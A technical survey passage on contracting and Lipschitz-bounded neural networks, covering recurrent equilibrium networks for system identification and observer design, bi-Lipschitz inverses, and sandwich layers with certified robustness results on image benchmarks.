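The two neurons always have the same slope, so the right-hand side equals 0.5ReLU(x(t)), which contracts. But the condition also has to cover the case where the first neuron is on and the second is off, which would give the right-hand side a slope of 2, so no P and Λ satisfy it. This model can still be represented, because a single neuron with weight 0.5 gives the same model and satisfies the condition. The richer multipliers for repeated activations are invalid for proving contraction, as they are for Lipschitz bounds, but they can still be used to prove that signals stay bounded.

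The fixed matrix P excludes some contracting models. One example is x(t+1) = −2ReLU(x(t)), with no input. Its state is zero or negative after one step and zero after two. The model meets the definition of contraction with K = 4 and α = 0.5, but the distance between two positive states doubles in the first step. With a single state, a fixed P can only multiply all distances by the same number, so every one-state REN that satisfies the condition brings any two states closer together at each step. Such a REN cannot reproduce this model, whatever its neurons and weights. A measure of distance that varies with the state would allow it, but the condition would be much harder to work with.

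In *Contracting Neural Networks*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) study simpler networks, including x(t+1) = σ(Wx(t) + Bu(t)). Their condition for activation slopes between 0 and 1 is the REN condition with A = 0, B₁ = I and D₁₁ = 0. They show that it allows more weight matrices than a condition that assumes only slopes between −1 and 1. They also parameterize exactly the matrices that satisfy their conditions. As with RENs, the parameterization is exact for the matrix inequality, which they prove is sufficient for contraction.

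## Identifying and estimating dynamical systems with RENs (2021 to 2026)

System identification means building a model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. Revay and colleagues fit RENs by minimizing the simulation error,

Σ‖y(t) − ỹ(t)‖²,

where ỹ is the measured output and y is the model's output when it runs through the whole record on its own. The model receives the recorded input and an initial state, but no measured outputs to correct it along the way.

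A method that needs less computation fits one-step predictions, so each step starts from a measured or estimated state. This can produce an unstable model even when the data come from a stable system. Suppose the true system is x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) and noise in the data leads to an estimated coefficient of 1.01. Each one-step prediction is off by only 2% of the state. In a simulation, however, each step starts from the model's own previous prediction. After 500 steps, the true state has shrunk to 0.7% of its initial value, while the model's state has grown 145-fold.

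More generally, if every one-step error is at most ε and the model's next state has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the current one, the simulation error after t steps is at most ε(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹). For L < 1 this bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L), but for L = 1.01 it is more than two million times ε after 1,000 steps.

*A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (2026) gives a real example, using a model that combines linear dynamics with a static neural network. During training on aircraft vibration data, the static network's loss fell steadily, but the whole model's simulation error quickly grew. A plausible explanation is that training lowered ε but raised L.

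One remedy is to train with a penalty that encourages stability. In *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025) found that, on a thermal process, an LSTM trained with such a penalty beat LSTMs trained without it. RENs need no penalty, because every parameter setting gives a contracting model. In *Control-Oriented System Identification*, Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025) expect models with properties known from physics to generalize better, even if they fit the training data slightly worse.

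### The F-16 vibration benchmark

The F-16 benchmark comes from a ground test in which a shaker on a wing vibrated the aircraft and three accelerometers recorded the response. It has seven experiments at different amplitudes, with 73,728 samples each. Revay and colleagues trained on experiments 1, 3, 5 and 7 and tested on 2, 4 and 6.

They compared RENs with an LSTM and an ordinary recurrent network (RNN), giving each model about 118,000 parameters. The RNN had 340 neurons, the LSTM had 170, and the RENs had 75 states and 150 neurons. The parameter count for the RENs includes only the free parameters, not the weights computed from them.

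The table gives the test error as a percentage of the size of the measured output. The observed sensitivity, found by a gradient search, is again a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| Prescribed γ | Error, acyclic REN | Sensitivity, acyclic REN | Error, general REN | Sensitivity, general REN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.0% | 8.8 | 30.3% | 9.1 |
| 20 | 25.7% | 17.5 | 26.8% | 17.1 |
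| 40 | 20.1% | 36.7 | 21.8% | 36.0 |
| 60 | 18.5% | 44.9 | 19.9% | 44.6 |
| 100 | 17.2% | 60.6 | 19.3% | 57.9 |
| none | 16.2% | 91.0 | 16.8% | 85.3 |

For γ up to 40, the search found sensitivities of at least 85% of the prescribed bound, so the bound is nearly tight. Compared with prescribing no bound, γ = 40 cut the acyclic REN's observed sensitivity by 60% but raised its error by about four percentage points, and γ = 10 nearly doubled the error. A tighter Lipschitz bound never improved the test error, so this benchmark doesn't show the better generalization that Sivaranjani and colleagues expect.

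Acyclic RENs had slightly lower errors than general ones at every γ. Every acyclic REN is also a general REN, so the gap must come from training or overfitting, not from what the models can represent. Revay and colleagues did not consider the difference significant.

With a loose bound, the RENs fitted the test data slightly better than the LSTM after a similar number of training steps. Their sensitivity was typically about a tenth of the RNN's. Without a prescribed γ, the acyclic REN had an error of 16%, compared with 24% for the contracting recurrent network from 2020, in which neurons do not feed one another within a time step.

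Revay and colleagues also searched for the input perturbations with norm below 0.05 that changed each model's output the most. The worst ones they found changed the output by 980 times their own norm for the RNN and 290 times for the LSTM, but only 37 and 8.6 times for two Lipschitz-bounded RENs. The RNN's output can therefore change by about 49, which is more than the norm of a standardized signal as long as one training sequence (32 for 1,024 samples). The output of a REN with a Lipschitz bound of γ = 10 cannot change by more than 0.5 under any perturbation of this size, even if the search missed the worst one.

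Some of the sensitivity may be real, since a lightly damped structure strongly amplifies vibrations near its resonances. A model whose γ is below the aircraft's own gain cannot reproduce that response, which may be why tight bounds cost so much accuracy. A frequency-weighted bound could help. Passing the input through a stable filter W₂ before the REN, and the REN's output through the inverse of another filter W₁, gives

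‖W₁Δy‖ ≤ γ‖W₂Δu‖.

W₁ and its inverse must both be stable. The designer can then allow a high gain near the resonances and keep it low elsewhere.

### Wiener–Hammerstein and later benchmarks

Revay and colleagues used a benchmark based on a Wiener–Hammerstein system, in which a static nonlinearity sits between two linear systems. The benchmark is an electronic circuit with strong internal noise. The team trained on two noisy records of 8,192 samples each and tested on two records without the added noise, one a sine sweep. Each model had about 42,000 parameters. RENs again gave the best trade-off between error and sensitivity, and were about 1% as sensitive as the RNN.

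Two benchmarks and one LSTM configuration are weak evidence that RENs are generally more accurate. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*, still treat the LSTM and the simpler, related gated recurrent unit (GRU) as the standard baselines, and note that benchmark comparisons have found neither consistently better.

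Evidence from other models with built-in stability is mixed. In the Cascaded Tanks benchmark, a pump feeds two water tanks that can overflow, and the training record has only 1,024 samples. *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models* (2025) lists test errors of 0.59 for a linear model, 0.54 for an RNN and 0.49 for an LSTM. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) tests networks of gain-bounded linear systems and static nonlinear layers. Their error was 0.316 with a complete parameterization of the linear parts and 0.430 with a faster but incomplete one. A built-in bound therefore does not necessarily make a model less accurate than an unconstrained network. But training could adjust the bound in this experiment, so the result does not show how much a fixed, tight bound would reduce accuracy.

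*ZNO* (2026) introduces another stable-by-design model, which had the lowest average error on three of five public benchmarks. S4D, a state-space model with diagonal linear dynamics, did better on Cascaded Tanks, and a low-order classical model had a much lower error than every neural model on an electromechanical positioning system. Stable models can still be hard to train. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) reports that one stable recurrent network captured the dynamics of Silverbox, an electronic circuit, while other stable recurrent networks failed to converge to a reliable model.

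### Removing states from a trained REN

A large REN may be too slow for a small device. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* removes states after training without losing the guarantees. The method restricts the state to a smaller subspace, spanned by the columns of a matrix V, and projects the next state back onto it after each step:

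x̂(t+1) = (VᵀPV)⁻¹VᵀP·x₊,

where x₊ is the next state that the full model would compute from Vx̂(t). This formula finds the nearest point in the subspace when the contraction matrix P measures length.

Such a projection never lengthens the difference between two states. If the full model shrinks that difference by a factor α, the reduced model does too, with contraction matrix VᵀPV. The same argument shows that the projection preserves a prescribed γ. These guarantees hold for any V with independent columns, even a single column, and however poorly the reduced model fits. An iterative algorithm then searches for a V that keeps the linear part accurate, but it is not guaranteed to converge.

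In a test on a random REN with 100 states, 100 neurons and γ = 2, reducing the model to 10 states gave output errors less than a tenth the size of the outputs. The reduction kept all 100 neurons, so it shrank only the linear part. A trained REN may be harder to shrink than a random one.

### Learning an observer

An observer estimates a system's state from its known inputs and its measurements, which usually cover only part of the state. The standard design, which David Luenberger pioneered, runs a copy of the plant model and corrects it with the measurement y:

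x̂(t+1) = f(x̂(t), u(t)) + l(x̂(t), u(t), y(t)).

The designer has to find a correction l that makes the estimate converge from any starting point, which is difficult for nonlinear plants. A detailed plant model f may also be too slow to run in real time.

Revay and colleagues replace the whole right-hand side with a contracting REN, x̂(t+1) = fₒ(x̂(t), u(t), y(t)). If the plant's measurement is y = g(x, u), the observer is correct when

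fₒ(x, u, g(x, u)) = f(x, u)

for all states and inputs in the operating region. An observer that starts at the true state then stays there, so the true trajectory is one of the observer's own trajectories. Contraction makes all the others converge to it.

The plant itself need not contract. Take x(t+1) = 1.02x(t) + u(t), which is unstable, and suppose a sensor measures x directly. The observer

x̂(t+1) = 0.5x̂(t) + 0.52y(t) + u(t)

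is correct, because 0.5 + 0.52 = 1.02, and its estimation error halves at every step. Contraction compares two copies of the observer that receive the same measurements, and the measurements carry the plant's growth.

This turns observer design into supervised learning. The designer samples states and inputs, uses the plant model to compute each measurement and next state, and trains the REN to predict the next state. The slow plant model runs only to generate the training data. The learned observer always contracts but may be slightly incorrect, whereas a Luenberger observer whose correction vanishes when the predicted and actual measurements agree is always correct but may not converge.

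A limit on the one-step error gives a limit on the estimation error. Suppose fₒ(x, u, g(x, u)) and f(x, u) never differ by more than ρ in the operating region. Let r(t) be the length of x̂(t) − x(t) as measured by P, which means √(ΔxᵀPΔx). One step of the observer multiplies this length by at most α, and the one-step error adds at most ρ√p₁, where p₁ is the largest eigenvalue of P. So

r(t+1) ≤ αr(t) + ρ√p₁,

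and r(t) eventually falls to ρ√p₁/(1 − α) or comes arbitrarily close to it. In Euclidean length, the estimation error settles to at most

ρ/(1 − α)·√(p₁/p₂),

where p₂ is the smallest eigenvalue of P. With P = I and ρ = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 for α = 0.9 but 1 for α = 0.99, so an observer that contracts slowly has to be much more accurate at each step.

Revay and colleagues state the bound with 2ρ/(1 − α), where their α is the factor for the squared length. The printed proof omits some terms, but the bound follows from the argument above because 1/(1 − √α) = (1 + √α)/(1 − α) < 2/(1 − α).

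Using the bound in practice is harder because training reduces the average squared error on the sampled points, while ρ is the worst error anywhere in the region. The bound also assumes no disturbances or sensor noise, although sensor noise of finite size has a limited effect because every contracting REN has a finite Lipschitz bound.

### The reaction-diffusion experiment

Revay and colleagues tested the method on an equation of a type that describes combustion,

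∂ξ/∂t = ∂²ξ/∂z² + ½ξ(1 − ξ)(ξ − ½), for 0 ≤ z ≤ 1.

The values at both ends are a known input, and the only sensor is in the middle. The simulation used 51 grid points. An acyclic REN with 51 states and 200 neurons was trained on 100,000 time steps in which the boundary value followed a random walk.

In the test, the plant started at ξ = 1 everywhere and the observer at 0. The observer's estimation error quickly decayed to nearly zero. A copy of the plant model that also started at 0 but received no measurements did not converge to the true state. Revay and colleagues take this as a sign that the plant is not contracting.

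The simulation supports that reading, but the printed equation does not. The slope of the reaction term never exceeds 1/8, while diffusion on an interval of length 1 damps differences at a rate of at least π², or about 9.9. Two solutions with the same boundary values would therefore converge quickly without any sensor. The simulated system presumably had weaker diffusion or a longer domain. With the printed diffusion term, the plant would contract on any domain shorter than about 9 units.

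Not every plant allows a contracting observer. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) proves that, for a class of continuous-time neural networks, an observer of the same form can meet the paper's contraction condition only if an associated linear system is detectable, meaning that any part of its state that never affects the measurements decays on its own.

A contracting observer may handle noise poorly. *Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* (2026) uses continuous-time RENs and adds a training term that makes the observer behave locally like a minimum-energy estimator, which computes the state that can account for the measurements with the smallest disturbances.

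RENs can also help to identify plants that are stable only under feedback. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a REN to represent a stable operator, then computes the plant model's output recursively from that operator.

### Recovering inputs with a bi-Lipschitz REN

An observer estimates a system's state, but sometimes the unknown is the input, such as the force behind a measured vibration. Estimating the input requires inverting the model, and a stable model can have an unstable inverse. For example, y(t) = u(t) − 2u(t−1) is stable because its output depends only on the current and previous inputs, and it has a gain of 3. Its inverse, u(t) = y(t) + 2u(t−1), doubles any error in u at every step, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps.

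*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* constructs RENs that avoid this problem. A model is bi-Lipschitz if there are numbers 0 < μ ≤ ν with

μ‖Δu‖ ≤ ‖Δy‖ ≤ ν‖Δu‖

for any two inputs and equal initial states. The upper bound is the usual Lipschitz bound. The lower bound means that different inputs give clearly different outputs. But it doesn't make the inverse stable, since the unstable example satisfies it with μ = 1 for all signals of finite size. The BiLipREN's inverse is therefore also required to contract.

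A single incremental IQC can guarantee all of this. Require the sum over time of

s = (Δy − μΔu)ᵀ(νΔu − Δy)

to be nonnegative for equal initial states. Completing the square shows that Δy then lies within ½(ν − μ)‖Δu‖ of ½(μ + ν)Δu, which gives both bounds. In the notation for RENs, Q = −I, S = ½(μ + ν)I and R = −μνI. Since Q ⪯ 0, the existing direct parameterization applies.

The REN condition for this IQC also makes D₂₂ invertible, so the output equation can be solved for the input:

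u = D₂₂⁻¹(y − C₂x − D₂₁w − b_y).

Substituting this into the other equations gives another REN with the same states and neurons, but with y as its input and u as its output. This inverse also contracts. If two copies of it receive the same y, then Δy = 0 and s = −μν‖Δu‖², which is never positive. The REN condition gives V₊ − V < s whenever the states differ, so V = ΔxᵀPΔx falls at every step. The same matrix P therefore proves contraction for both the model and its inverse.

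If noise changes the measured output by a signal of size d, the reconstructed input changes by at most d/μ. With μ = 0.1, for example, the inverse may amplify noise tenfold, so μ can't be too small if the reconstruction is to be useful. A wrong initial state adds an error that decays exponentially.

The bi-Lipschitz requirement excludes many ordinary systems. Inputs and outputs must have the same dimension, and the output must respond to the input within the same time step. Even a pure delay, y(t) = u(t−1), fails the second condition because recovering the current input requires the next output.

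## Sandwich layers (2023)

RENs and LBENs start from a dense matrix XᵀX + εI and set the connections between neurons to match its entries. In a deep feedforward network, each layer feeds only the next, so most entries of the matrix in its Lipschitz test must be zero, which XᵀX does not ensure. A dense factor is also wastefully large. For eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, a square factor covering all 1,024 neurons has over a million entries, about nine times as many as the weight matrices between those layers.

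Wang and Manchester found a factorization that keeps the zeros. It gives a direct and complete parameterization of the feedforward networks that satisfy the 2019 matrix inequality, and the same formulas describe a new kind of layer, the sandwich layer.

### Factoring the matrix layer by layer

For a network with m hidden layers, the inequality requires H ⪰ 0, where the diagonal blocks of H are

γI, 2Λ₀, 2Λ₁, …, 2Λₘ₋₁, γI.

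The blocks just below the main diagonal are −Λ₀W₀, …, −Λₘ₋₁Wₘ₋₁, −Wₘ, the blocks just above it are their transposes, and all other off-diagonal blocks are zero, so the matrix is block-tridiagonal. Because the multipliers Λₖ are diagonal, each middle block on the main diagonal must also be a diagonal matrix.

Block Cholesky factorization, which writes H as PPᵀ with P block lower-triangular, produces the tridiagonal pattern automatically. With one hidden layer, take

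P = [√γ·I, 0, 0; −V₀, D₀, 0; 0, −V₁, D₁].

Multiplying out gives

PPᵀ = [γI, −√γ·V₀ᵀ, 0; −√γ·V₀, V₀V₀ᵀ + D₀D₀ᵀ, −D₀V₁ᵀ; 0, −V₁D₀ᵀ, V₁V₁ᵀ + D₁D₁ᵀ].

The corners are zero whatever the blocks of P contain. More layers just continue the two diagonals of P.

What remains is to make VₖVₖᵀ + DₖDₖᵀ diagonal. Let Ψₖ be a diagonal matrix with entries exp(dₖᵢ) for any real numbers dₖᵢ, and set

Dₖ = √2·ΨₖAₖ, Vₖ = √2·ΨₖBₖ, with AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ = I.

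The diagonal block is then 2Ψₖ², so Λₖ = Ψₖ². For the output layer, √γ·I replaces √2·Ψₖ. Comparing the blocks below the diagonal with those of H gives the weights:

W₀ = √(2γ)·Ψ₀⁻¹B₀,

Wₖ = 2Ψₖ⁻¹BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁ for the other hidden layers,

Wₘ = √(2γ)·BₘAₘ₋₁ᵀΨₘ₋₁.

Each weight matrix after the first depends on the parameters of both its own layer and the previous one, a coupling that is absent when each layer's norm is limited separately.

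The main text of Wang and Manchester's paper gives the multiplier as ½Ψₖ², while the proofs in its appendix use Ψₖ². The smaller value comes from leaving the factors of √2 out of P, which halves the middle blocks. The weights are the same either way, but Ψₖ² is the multiplier that works in the inequality with γI at both ends.

### The Cayley transform

The construction now needs free parameters for pairs of matrices with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Equivalently, the columns of the stacked matrix [Aᵀ; Bᵀ] must be orthonormal. For a layer with p inputs and q neurons, take any q × q matrix X and any p × q matrix Y, and compute

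Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY,

Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z), Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

This is a rectangular version of the Cayley transform. The inverse always exists, because vᵀ(I + Z)v = ‖v‖² + ‖Yv‖² is positive for every nonzero v. To check the columns, note that Z + Zᵀ = 2YᵀY, so

(I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) + 4YᵀY = I + Z + Zᵀ + ZᵀZ = (I + Z)ᵀ(I + Z).

Multiplying by (I + Z)⁻¹ on the right and its transpose on the left gives AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

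With one input and one neuron, X cancels and the formulas become A = (1 − Y²)/(1 + Y²) and B = −2Y/(1 + Y²). As Y ranges over the real numbers, the point (A, B) covers the whole unit circle except (−1, 0), which it approaches as |Y| grows.

Each training step requires inverting one q × q matrix per layer. Z combines a term linear in X with a term quadratic in Y, so Wang and Manchester give X and Y separate trainable scales.

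### The layer and its Lipschitz bound

The weight matrix Wₖ contains Bₖ from its own layer and Aₖ₋₁ from the previous one. Cutting the network between these two factors gives layers that share no parameters:

h_out = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bh_in + b).

The activation sits between two matrices, hence the name. The network starts with h₀ = √γ·x, applies m sandwich layers, and outputs y = √γ·Bₘhₘ + bₘ.

A short calculation shows that the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Take two inputs that differ by Δh, let Δv and Δz be the differences before and after the activation, and write q = ΨΔz. The slope constraint with multiplier Ψ² says that (Δv − Δz)ᵀΨ²Δz ≥ 0. Since ΨΔv = √2·BΔh, this means

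‖q‖² ≤ √2·ΔhᵀBᵀq.

The output difference is √2·Aᵀq, and AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, so

‖Δh_out‖² = 2‖q‖² − 2‖Bᵀq‖² ≤ 2√2·ΔhᵀBᵀq − 2‖Bᵀq‖² = ‖Δh‖² − ‖Δh − √2·Bᵀq‖².

The right-hand side is at most ‖Δh‖². The final matrix Bₘ has norm at most 1, so the two factors of √γ give the network a Lipschitz bound of γ.

If σ is the identity, the layer reduces to the matrix 2AᵀB, whose norm is at most 1 because the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Every matrix with norm at most 1 has this form, so sandwich layers include all 1-Lipschitz linear layers. For a single number w between −1 and 1, a = ½(√(1 + w) + √(1 − w)) and b = ½(√(1 + w) − √(1 − w)) satisfy a² + b² = 1 and 2ab = w. For a matrix, the same formulas apply to its singular values.

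Like the multiplier in an LBEN, Ψ adds new functions for activations such as tanh, whose shape it changes, but not for ReLU.

Convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across an image, use the same construction after a Fourier transform. If the image wraps around at its edges, the Fourier transform splits the convolution into one small complex matrix per frequency, and the layer applies the Cayley transform to each matrix separately. A 32 × 32 image with 64 output channels requires 544 inverses of 64 × 64 matrices. The activation has to act on pixels, so every layer transforms to the frequency domain and back twice. Later constructions avoid the Fourier transform.

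### Factoring the absolute value

The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has weights W₀ = [1; −1] and W₁ = [1, 1], and the matrix inequality gives its exact Lipschitz constant of 1. The factorization with γ = 1 and Ψ = I is

B₀ = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2, A₀ = ½[1, 1; 1, 1], B₁ = (1, 1)/√2, A₁ = 0.

Here B₀B₀ᵀ = ½[1, −1; −1, 1] and A₀A₀ᵀ = ½[1, 1; 1, 1], which add up to I. Because B₁B₁ᵀ = 1, A₁ must be 0. The weight formulas give the original network's weights, √2·B₀ = [1; −1] and √2·B₁A₀ᵀ = [1, 1]. The corresponding free parameters are X₀ = 0, Y₀ = (−1, 1)/√2, X₁ = 0 and Y₁ = (−1, −1)ᵀ/√2.

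The output of the sandwich layer is h₁ = |x|·(1, 1)/√2, a vector of length |x|, and B₁ maps it to |x|. Neither step increases the distance between two inputs, although both weight matrices have spectral norm √2. The example also confirms the multiplier, since the inequality holds with Λ = I and fails with Λ = ½I.

Limiting every weight matrix to norm 1 would exclude this network. Brau and colleagues point out that no stack of ReLU layers with such limits can represent the absolute value while preserving the size of gradients, so none can equal |x|. Adding a layer's input to its output also avoids this problem, since x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. With such residual connections, 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region. Brau and colleagues describe the question as open for functions with several outputs.

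### Completeness

Wang and Manchester prove that a feedforward network satisfies the matrix inequality if and only if the weight formulas can produce it. The construction of H above proves the "if" direction. They prove the "only if" direction by taking a network that satisfies the inequality with multipliers Λₖ, setting Ψₖ = Λₖ^(1/2), and working forwards through the layers.

The first weight matrix gives B₀ = Ψ₀W₀/√(2γ). The top left part of H, which must be positive semidefinite, then requires I − B₀B₀ᵀ ⪰ 0, so there is a square matrix A₀ with A₀A₀ᵀ = I − B₀B₀ᵀ. If A₀ is invertible, the next weight matrix gives

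B₁ = ½Ψ₁W₁Ψ₀⁻¹(A₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

and so on to the output, where √γ·I again replaces √2·Ψₘ. A pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse if A₀ is singular, as it is for |x|.

The pairs (Aₖ, Bₖ) found this way may include some that the Cayley transform cannot produce. The formula for Aᵀ implies I + Aᵀ = 2(I + Z)⁻¹, so the transform never produces an A with eigenvalue −1. It produces every other pair with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I when Z = (I − Aᵀ)(I + Aᵀ)⁻¹ and Y = −½Bᵀ(I + Z).

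The missing pairs do not exclude any networks, because Aₖ is not unique. For any orthogonal matrix Q, replacing Aₖ with AₖQ and Bₖ₊₁ with Bₖ₊₁Q leaves AₖAₖᵀ, Bₖ₊₁Bₖ₊₁ᵀ and every weight matrix unchanged. Wang and Manchester choose Q so that AₖQ does not have the eigenvalue −1.

Such a Q always exists, and it only has to flip the signs of some columns. For a diagonal matrix S of signs, AₖS has the eigenvalue −1 exactly when det(Aₖ + S) = 0. This determinant is linear in each sign, and the product of all the signs appears in it with coefficient 1, so some choice of signs makes it nonzero. With one neuron, the flip replaces the unreachable point (−1, 0) with (1, 0).

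The formulas contain no ε, so they also cover networks on the boundary of the inequality, such as |x| with γ = 1. LBENs and RENs use a fixed ε, which excludes these networks.

### Fitting a square wave

A function with jumps is a good test of a Lipschitz bound because the best fit uses all the slope the bound allows. Wang and Manchester fitted a square wave alternating between 0 and 1, using 300 samples and networks with eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters.

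They compared sandwich layers with three other designs. Orthogonal layers use weight matrices that preserve length. Almost orthogonal layers (AOL) divide each column of a free matrix by a number computed from its overlaps with the other columns, which keeps the norm at or below 1 without a matrix inverse. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), which Alexandre Araujo and colleagues introduced, have the residual form

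h_out = h_in − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀh_in + b),

where T is a positive diagonal matrix with WᵀW ⪯ T. The table shows the largest slope found by a gradient search, as a percentage of the prescribed bound γ.

| Prescribed γ | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

At γ = 10, the sandwich network came closest to the ideal fit, a steep ramp of slope 10 at the jump. SLL networks matched it only at γ = 1. Wang and Manchester show that rescaling a 1-Lipschitz SLL layer to a larger γ does not produce every residual layer that satisfies the corresponding matrix inequality. This may not fully explain the gap, since a low percentage can also mean that training failed to use the available slope.

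In the γ = 1 model, the spectral norms of the sandwich network's weight matrices multiply to 65.9, so the product bound is about 66 times too large. With Ψ = I, the weight matrix 2BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀ can have norm 2, because Bₖ and Aₖ₋₁ belong to different layers and can both have norm 1. But within each layer, AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ = I forces a trade-off, so if Bₖ feeds a combination of neurons at full strength, Aₖ passes none of it on.

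Scaling alone may account for part of the 65.9, since Ψ can inflate the norms of a ReLU network without changing its function. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, measured this effect on a small MNIST network. The product bound was 26.78, and a semidefinite method lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Just rescaling the neurons to minimize the product achieved a little over half of that reduction, giving 21.94 in 31 seconds.

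### Image classification in 2023

The larger experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). Wang and Manchester first measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. With perturbations of Euclidean length up to 36/255, or about 0.14 for pixel values between 0 and 1, a sandwich network with 12 million parameters classified 47.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. The largest SLL network had 118 million parameters and reached 44.0%, and the largest orthogonal network had 48 million and reached 42.5%. Each training epoch took 23 seconds for the sandwich network and 121 seconds for the SLL network.

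The gap was similar on Tiny-ImageNet, where a sandwich network with 10 million parameters reached 29.3% and an SLL network with 314 million reached 24.6%. On CIFAR-10, SLL did slightly better but used 41 million parameters, compared with 3 million for the sandwich network.

These figures come from attacks, so they can overstate robustness. The certified figures count only test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

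| Dataset and model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SLL small | 41 million | 44.9% | 34.7% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL extra large | 236 million | 46.5% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-100, sandwich | 26 million | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SLL small | 167 million | 26.6% | 19.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
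| Tiny-ImageNet, SLL extra large | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 12.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, sandwich | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the extra-large SLL network was better than the sandwich network at every radius, and even the small SLL network was slightly better at the two larger radii. On Tiny-ImageNet, the sandwich network was better throughout, with far fewer parameters. Both designs normalized the last layer, which helps when there are many classes but can raise the whole network's Lipschitz constant above 1, so the certificates have to correct for it.

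With a well-chosen bound γ, every design except AOL could also beat an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, although too small a γ reduced accuracy. Sandwich networks got below the ordinary network's final test error in less than half as many epochs. On the F-16 data, by contrast, tightening the bound on a REN never reduced the test error.

Certified accuracy has since risen. Without extra training data, the best earlier CIFAR-100 result at radius 36/255 listed in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) is 40.2%, from the 2025 network BRONet. The paper's own network reaches 44.1% on CIFAR-100 and 35.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, also without extra data. With generated training images, a larger version certifies 55.2% on CIFAR-100, and a model with two billion parameters certifies 41.2% on ImageNet.

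### What the inequality leaves out

The parameterization is complete for the matrix inequality, but the inequality ignores biases, which cancel when one subtracts two responses. Consider

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3).

The network's slope alternates between 0 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Swapping the biases of the second and third neurons makes both positive terms switch on before either negative one, so the slope reaches 2. Both networks have the same weights, so any Lipschitz bound computed from weights alone must be at least 2 for both. A sandwich network with γ = 1 therefore cannot have these weights, even with the original biases.

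Kuang and colleagues prove that this looseness can grow in proportion to the width of a layer, and they propose an activation that maps each hidden number v to the pair (cos v, sin v). Shifting v rotates the pair, so weights can replace biases, and the pair always moves at the same speed as v.

With this activation, the product of spectral norms becomes a competitive Lipschitz bound. In classification tests, networks with this activation reached a lower cross-entropy loss than sandwich, AOL and SLL networks for most of the bounds tested. But the bound is not built into the weights, so a constrained optimization method has to steer the product to its target during training.

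### Rewriting the layers as LBENs

*Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) shows that sandwich, AOL and SLL networks are special cases of LBENs with the same prescribed bound. The equilibrium networks of Winston and Kolter are also special cases if their bound is at most 1. It was already clear that every well-posed network is an LBEN for some large enough γ, but a larger γ means smaller certified radii.

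To keep γ unchanged, Havens and colleagues relax the LBEN condition from ≻ to ⪰:

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)CᵀC − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ ⪰ 0.

The strict version was needed only to guarantee a unique solution, which feedforward networks have anyway. The |x| network shows why the change matters. It has W = 0, U = [1; −1] and C = [1, 1], so with Λ = I and γ = 1 the left-hand side is

2I − [1, 1; 1, 1] − [1, −1; −1, 1] = 0.

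A single sandwich layer always gives zero in the same way, because AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, so the LBEN formula can reproduce it at γ = 1 only with ε = 0. A deeper sandwich network is rewritten by stacking its hidden layers into one vector, placing the matrices 2Ψₖ⁻¹BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁ just below the diagonal of W, and using the multipliers Ψₖ². For an AOL network, Λ = I is enough.

SLL networks also carry their input forward unchanged. The rewriting treats that input as extra neurons with the identity as their activation, which is allowed because its slope is 1. The Lipschitz proof again rests on the slope constraint, now with multiplier T⁻¹. If the input changes by Δh and Δv = WᵀΔh, then WᵀW ⪯ T gives

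‖Δh_out‖² ≤ ‖Δh‖² − 4(Δv − Δz)ᵀT⁻¹Δz ≤ ‖Δh‖².

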